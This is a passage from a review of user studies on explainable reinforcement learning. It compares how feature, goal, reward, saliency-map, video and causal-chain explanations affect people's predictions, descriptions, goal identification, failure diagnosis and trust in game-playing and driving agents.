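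A second analysis compared the kinds of cause regardless of method. Features ranked first, future values second, and rewards and transition probabilities tied for last. This analysis used only the highest-ranked explanation of each kind. Every list had two feature explanations but only one future-value explanation, so features had two chances to rank highly. That alone could put features ahead, since features and future values tied when both came from the causal framework. It can't explain why future values ranked above rewards and transition probabilities, which also had two explanations each.

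The paper gives its starting threshold for statistical significance as 0.5, apparently a misprint for 0.05, since dividing 0.05 by the 21 comparisons between methods gives the paper's corrected threshold of 0.0024. The misprint doesn't affect the conclusions, because the reported p-values are below 0.0001. More seriously, the test assumes independent rankings, but each person ranked all seven explanations, so moving one up the list pushed others down.

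The results were similar across age groups, genders and people who drove more or less often.

### Whether people want goals or features

Gyevnar and colleagues recommend giving priority to explanations by purpose, while Nashed and colleagues found that people like explanations by features. The two studies' results are closer than these conclusions suggest. In the first study, explanations scored about the same whether people were asked for purposes or for influences on the car. In the second, the causal framework's explanations by future values tied for first place with its explanations by current features. According to Nashed and colleagues, both kinds refer to state features. But explanations by future values can describe conditions that don't hold yet, which makes them closer to explanations by purpose.

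The low ranking of explanations that cite rewards is only weak evidence against explaining behaviour by goals, because a reward is not the same as a goal. A passenger who hears that the car earns a small reward for staying in the right-hand lane learns little about where it is going or what it is trying to avoid.

Wording may also have favoured features, since "Because the right lane was empty" is a natural sentence, whereas people usually introduce a purpose with "to" or "in order to". The explanations also differed in detail. In one example, the earlier feature method gave only the car's position in the left lane as the reason it moved right. The causal framework added that the car was two seconds from a collision in that lane and that the right lane was empty. People may have preferred the second explanation for its extra detail as much as for its causal method. Participants in Gyevnar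 and colleagues' study rated longer explanations more highly, particularly those about purposes or mechanisms.

Another difference is what viewers already knew. Anyone watching a car on a highway can assume that it is trying to make progress without hitting anything. They learn something new from "Because a collision was two seconds away" and can infer the goal of avoiding it. This fits Böhm and Pfister's suggestion that people don't mention a goal when it seems self-evident. In Gyevnar and colleagues' study, the writers knew the car's destination, but the raters didn't and couldn't see it, so an explanation that mentioned it could give them new information. Similarly, Ana didn't know the shared taxi's goal when it went to collect Ben.

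The listener's role may also matter. In a second study of about 200 people, Nashed and colleagues told some participants that they were passengers with no control over the car and others that they were drivers who could take over. Participants rated explanations for trust, understanding and whether an explanation was necessary. The two groups' ratings differed significantly only for explanations that cited future values. This may be because a driver who might have to take over can use information about the car's predictions, but the study did not establish the reason.

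None of these studies varied whether people knew the goal while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do this by showing everyone the same clip but telling only half the car's destination, then asking both halves to rank explanations of equal length. If people leave out goals because they are obvious, the half told the destination should rank goal explanations lower than the other half does.

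## What explanations do for users' understanding

A passenger may like an explanation of a taxi's route and still be unable to say which road the taxi will take tomorrow. To find out whether explanations improve understanding, researchers have to give people a task that requires it, but they seldom do. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable RL, only 16 of which included a user study of any kind.

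Studies with users don't always test what those users know about the agent. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) had 12 people read two explanations and answer the question "Does this explanation make sense?" Nine said yes to each, and nearly all the others said yes after rereading it. These answers don't show what the participants knew about the agent, because a false explanation can also make sense.

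Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, gave 50 people the more demanding task of following a decision tree that imitates an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. The published tree first tests whether feature 13, an unlabelled output of a neural network, is above 0.81. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's output. A participant could therefore get full marks by comparing numbers, without learning anything about how the agent plays.

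Other studies come closer to testing understanding by asking people to predict an agent's next action, describe how it works, identify its goal or find out why it failed.

### Predicting the next action

Madumal and colleagues tested explanations from their action influence model on 120 people in four groups of 30. Everyone watched five clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. Three groups could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action, and received a sentence and a diagram in reply. All four groups then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next.

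| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal chain from the action to the goal | 10.90 |
| The same chain, with actions broken into smaller steps | 10.20 |

A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. When "I don't know" earned no points, the group with causal chains got 68% of the available points and the group without explanations got 53%.

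The group with the simpler causal chains scored significantly higher than the first two groups, but the group with the more detailed chains did not. Following the extra detail may have taken enough attention to offset its benefit. The second group and the simpler-chain group both received a sentence and a diagram, so the format probably doesn't explain the difference between their scores. The causal chains also linked the action to destroyed units and buildings.

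Four of the eight clips required participants to combine chains they had seen separately. Participants did only slightly worse on these, which suggests they had not just memorised answers. But they may have learned more about the game than about the agent. They could have predicted its moves by assuming that it played well, as the researchers' equations did, and this would fail for an agent with a bad habit.

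*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar test of explanations that also name the later action the current one makes possible. Ninety people each worked through three scenarios, each with a different type of explanation, and answered four questions per scenario. The table shows how many answers were correct.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal chain | Causal chain and later action |
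|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy an enemy base | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Naming the later action gave significantly better results than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better results than an ordinary causal chain only in the third. In the first two scenarios, participants predicted what the agent would do, but in the third they controlled part of the map and chose which of their own actions would help the agent most. An explanation that names the step the agent is preparing for comes close to telling a teammate what to do. This is useful in practice, but it may be weak evidence of how well people understood the agent's policy.

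The evidence for ordinary causal chains is weaker here than in the 120-person study. They did better than having no explanation only in the first scenario, and only in a test that treated all answers as independent, although each person gave four. In a test that compared people's scores, the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.056).

Showing people which objects matter to an agent did not improve their predictions of its moves overall in a study of Ms. Pac-Man. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) showed 40 people ten clips that each stopped just before the agent chose a direction. Half of them then saw three screenshots from the clip. The other half saw the same frames as object saliency maps, which shade each object by how much removing it would change the Q-value of the agent's action. The screenshot group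 predicted 56.5% of the moves correctly and the saliency group 58.0%, but the difference was not significant.

The averages hide large differences between clips. In one clip, the agent could turn left toward a cherry or continue down toward some pellets. Of the people shown screenshots, 75% predicted that it would go left, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry. Of the people shown saliency maps, 60% correctly predicted that it would continue down. People also predicted significantly better with saliency maps in one other clip, and better with screenshots in a third clip.

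People who know a game can often guess a sensible move without help, so an explanation is most valuable when the agent's priorities differ from theirs, as in the cherry clip. The maps left out the walls and didn't make clear what each object was, so the study compared two incomplete pictures. A group that saw both would have shown whether the maps add anything to a screenshot.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed CausalXRL, tested its causal graphs on eight experienced strategy game players. Each player answered different questions with and without a graph. They got 8 out of 8 right with a graph and 4 out of 8 right without one, when they could look back through earlier states and see Shapley values for the features. Even if all 16 answers were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

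One of the questions was which of the player's unit types would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units. The answer depends on the arrows in the graph, so participants may have read it from the display. The researchers call the results exploratory.

The choice of comparison matters in larger studies too. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations of how several agents' tasks depend on one another. Users answered significantly more questions correctly with these explanations than with a baseline that described each agent separately, across all three types of question, including what tasks could occur next. Because the baseline left out how the tasks were connected, the result shows that this information is useful but not that one way of presenting it is better than another.

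### Describing how the agent works

Someone who correctly predicts an agent's moves may be using a simple rule that happens to work, so Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, also asked people to describe the agent's method in their own words. They built a small strategy game in which the agent repeatedly chooses which of four areas to attack, and recruited 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither.

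The reward bars showed a reward decomposition, with one bar for each of six kinds of future reward, such as damage to enemy forts. The saliency maps showed which properties of the objects, such as their health or whether they were friendly, most affected each bar. After 14 decisions, participants wrote their descriptions, which the researchers scored mainly on four basic ideas, worth 25% each.

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither kind of explanation alone produced a significant improvement. The researchers then combined groups to isolate the effect of each kind. People who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The corresponding result for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). The evidence that reward bars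 help is therefore stronger than the evidence for saliency maps, but it doesn't show that reward bars help more, because these tests did not compare the two directly.

The reward bars helped some participants spot an error in the agent's forecasts. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked at random and hit its own side. It no longer did this, but its Q-values still included large penalties for damaging friendly units, even when it was about to attack an enemy. Only eight participants noticed the error, and all of them had seen the reward bars. As in Cliffworld, the agent based its choices on the mistaken forecasts, so a true explanation of those choices has to include them.

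Other differences are harder to interpret. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the reward bars. But the tutorial had introduced the bars as the agent's prediction of its future score, so some participants may have just repeated this. The saliency maps had their main advantage on one observation, that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 people who noticed this, 10 had seen the maps. About half of all participants had seen them, so seven or eight would be expected by chance.

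At every decision, seeing both explanations also slowed participants by more than the sum of the delays from saliency maps alone and reward bars alone. Participants who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined. One of them complained that it was "confusing all around" to work out what mattered most from the maps and bars.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) classifies 363 written explanations by the reasoning behind them to study how people arrive at such descriptions. People who tried to work out the costs and trade-offs in the robot's reward function learned its policy better than those who tried to copy what they had seen it do in earlier examples. However, people chose their own way of reasoning, so those who looked for trade-offs may have been better learners to begin with.

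### Identifying the agent's goal

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different reward functions. The first earned rewards for eating dots and the second for eating energy pills and ghosts. The third earned them for every moment it survived, while the fourth received a penalty for every moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to lose a life. The researchers then gave 100 people a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals it was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

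- **Dataset Similarity Explanation** plays a video of what the agent did at a similar moment in its training.
- **TRD Summarisation** gives the rewards that the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps, in words and a chart.
- **Optimal Action Description** states the agent's next action in words.
- **SARFA** is the saliency map that highlights what supports the chosen action over the alternatives.

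Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the table, confident answers are those that participants marked "confident" or "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct answers | Share of answers that were confident | Correct among confident answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
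| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

The second score comes mostly from one goal. With the expected rewards, participants were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that was trying to lose a life, but averaged only about 30% for the other three. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from a minus sign. To tell the other goals apart, they had to work out how often each would produce a reward and how large that reward would be.

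Descriptions of the next action also did well for only one goal, survival, at 46.5%. Part of this score may come from participants guessing survival often, since they chose it in 144 of 400 answers although it was correct in only 100. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe the agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than trying to die.

With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. A saliency map can highlight a ghost because the agent is running away from it or heading for it. The user has to guess the reason, and will probably guess the one a human player would have.

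The video was the only explanation that helped people do better than guessing on every goal, with accuracy from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating energy pills and ghosts. With it, 44 people identified at least three of the four goals they saw, compared with no more than nine for any other explanation. But a video of an agent's behaviour gives people more of the evidence from which they usually infer goals, rather than a stated cause. No group watched ordinary clips of the agents, so the study can't show whether choosing a similar moment from training made any difference.

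The researchers also marked answers against the reward function from training, which is a problem because an agent may acquire a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did. If an agent rewarded for survival had learned to stay in one corner, a participant who noticed this would have had no correct option. Towers and colleagues report that their agents sometimes made moves that served their own goals poorly, which may have made the task harder.

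### Finding the cause of a failure

The largest improvement came from a study in which people had to explain why an agent had failed. Singh and colleagues showed 70 people videos of their coffee-making agents after someone had changed the kitchen. Everyone also saw four snapshots from each video. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with an image, generated by the reverse world model, of the scene the agent would have expected. Participants gave the cause of the failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

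| What had changed | Correct with the generated images | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| An ingredient or device the agent needed had moved | 86% | 33% |
| An ingredient or device the agent needed was missing | 84% | 42% |
| Something blocked an ingredient or device the agent needed | 62% | 27% |
| An object the agent did not need was missing | 27% | 3% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

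The difference was significant in every scenario. People took about three and a half minutes per scenario with or without the images.

The last type of change was the hardest because it defies common sense. The absence of something that isn't in the recipe wouldn't disrupt a person making coffee, but it disrupted the agent because the agent had trained in one kitchen that never changed. Even with the images, nearly three-quarters of participants missed this cause.

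These results have a simpler explanation than that the images helped people understand the agent. People with the images could look for differences between the current kitchen and the original one, which the other participants had no picture of. A third group given an ordinary photograph of the training kitchen might have done just as well, without any information from inside the agent. The comparison still helps someone who wants coffee made, since putting the object back should solve the problem. But Singh and colleagues did not test whether participants could use what they had learned to change the agent's behaviour.

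The researchers also trained the agents to be unusually fragile so that each failure would have one clear cause. An agent trained in many kitchens may fail for several reasons at once, and it may not act as if it were in any particular scene.

### Why success at one task doesn't establish success at another

Three people might know different things about the taxi. A regular passenger has noticed that it takes the long road whenever a warning light comes on, and can predict every turn without knowing why the light matters. An official at the taxi company knows that it weighs safety against speed, but not how much weight it gives each, and so can't predict its choice on a mildly icy day. A mechanic finds that snow on a sensor caused this morning's wrong turn, but may not know about the warning light pattern or the taxi's objectives.

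In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing each explanation. The group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote the best descriptions. On three of the 14 decisions, however, that group made the worst predictions and the group with no explanations made the best. On one of these decisions, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's own health, which units were friendly and the enemies' health, and predicted wrongly. No group's predictions improved over the session.

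When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, every group did no better than guessing, with or without explanations. For four other decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to improve predictions. An average over all 14 decisions would mostly reflect how many decisions of each type the researchers included.

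A method can help with one task but not another. SARFA's saliency maps helped chess players solve puzzles, but people who used them to identify Ms. Pac-Man's goal did slightly worse than chance. RACCER improved people's predictions but not their ability to tell a cautious agent from a fast one. Both methods explain a single choice, which leaves out most of what distinguishes one goal from another.

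Failure diagnosis differs from the other tasks because the cause of a failure may lie outside the agent. Singh and colleagues' participants had to find a change in the kitchen. A developer more often has to decide whether the environment, the policy or the reward function is at fault, but no participants in these studies had to choose among the three.

### Whether people know when they have understood

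The Ms. Pac-Man study gives strong reasons not to rely on asking people whether an explanation helped, although asking is much easier than testing them. People rated their understanding almost as highly with the description of the next action as with the video (3.50 against 3.56), but with the description they identified the goal only about half as often. They gave the lowest rating to the expected rewards, which produced the second-best results.

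Users' confidence in an answer was a better guide to whether it was right with some explanations than with others. With the video, people were right 31% of the time when they felt unconfident and 60% when they felt very confident. With the description of the next action, the figures were about 29% and 21%. Acting only on confident answers would therefore help a developer who used the video but not one who used the description. Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies, which also used agents with different reward functions, found the same combination of poor performance and high confidence.

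Ratings can also be too low. Madumal and colleagues' causal chains improved people's predictions but did not significantly raise their ratings of how well they understood the agent. People rated the chains as more complete and satisfying than the lists of variables. In the 90-person study, ratings followed performance more closely. The share of people who gave the top rating for understanding rose from 19% to 42% in the collaborative scenario, where naming the later action had helped most, and hardly changed in the rescue scenario.

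The eight experts in the CausalXRL study rated the understanding they gained from graphs of particular moments at 4.63 out of 5 on average. One of them first thought that two arrows in opposite directions contradicted each other, and saw that they represented a trade-off only after the experimenter explained, which is help that a user working alone would not have.

### Trust as a measure of success

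Madumal and colleagues expected that people who understood the agent better would trust it more, but they found no significant effect on trust. They suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that the agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player." The second possibility is a good reason not to make higher trust the goal of explanations. The saliency maps of the Breakout agent that relied on hints were useful because they lowered students' opinion of it.

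In the coffee study, people with the generated images reported more trust, more satisfaction and less mental effort, although they had watched the agent fail four times. But the trust questionnaire included the statement "I am wary of the tool", and some participants may have taken "the tool" to mean the error reports rather than the agent.

Researchers can also measure trust by what people do. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants chose whether they or an AI system would estimate the price of a house, and could receive a gift depending on the result. They were given no explanation, scores for the importance of each feature, or counterfactual explanations that used either a single value or a range of values. Only the counterfactuals with a range improved both understanding and this measure of trust compared with no explanation.

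The system in that study predicted prices and was not an RL agent, but the result is relevant to methods such as RACCER, which present a single alternative state. A passenger told "At a crash risk of 4%, the taxi would have taken the long road" still doesn't know what it would have done at 3.5%. The range "at any risk above 3%" covers that case and shows how close the decision was. Researchers have yet to test whether ranges help people understand an agent that makes a series of decisions.

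### Whether the cause or the presentation made the difference

These studies seldom isolate the kind of cause that an explanation cites. Towers and colleagues compared a video, a chart with text, a sentence and a picture. The two that best helped people identify the agent's goal were about the future, and the two worst were about the next action. This might suggest that people identify goals more easily from expected consequences, but the best explanation was also the only video, so its format may have helped. A fairer test would present the information about the future as both text and video, and do the same for the next action.

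Anderson and colleagues' reward bars and saliency maps also differed in both content and format. Madumal and colleagues came closest to changing only the content when they compared causal chains with lists of affected variables, because they presented both as a sentence with a diagram. Their results support telling users how an action leads to a goal, at least when users have to predict an agent's next action in a game like StarCraft.

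Small samples are another problem. With 20 people in each group, Iyer and colleagues could not rule out that object saliency maps improve predictions by as much as nine percentage points or worsen them by several, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean the maps were useless. Towers and colleagues had more participants but asked each of them only four questions per explanation, and some said they found the explanations or the survey itself confusing.

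The participants may also have been poorly suited to the task. Towers and colleagues designed it to resemble debugging but recruited members of the public. A developer who knows how rewards work might learn much more from a chart of the next 40 steps than these participants did.

Nearly all the agents played simple games. Gajcin and colleagues note that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations of RL mostly to gridworlds and Atari games. Simple games make experiments easier to control. Anderson and colleagues built their own game because StarCraft II offers around 10²⁶ possible actions and different viewers notice different decisions. In their game, everyone considered the same 14 choices among four areas. Some participants who saw both kinds of explanation still found it too much, and city traffic would give people far more to take in.
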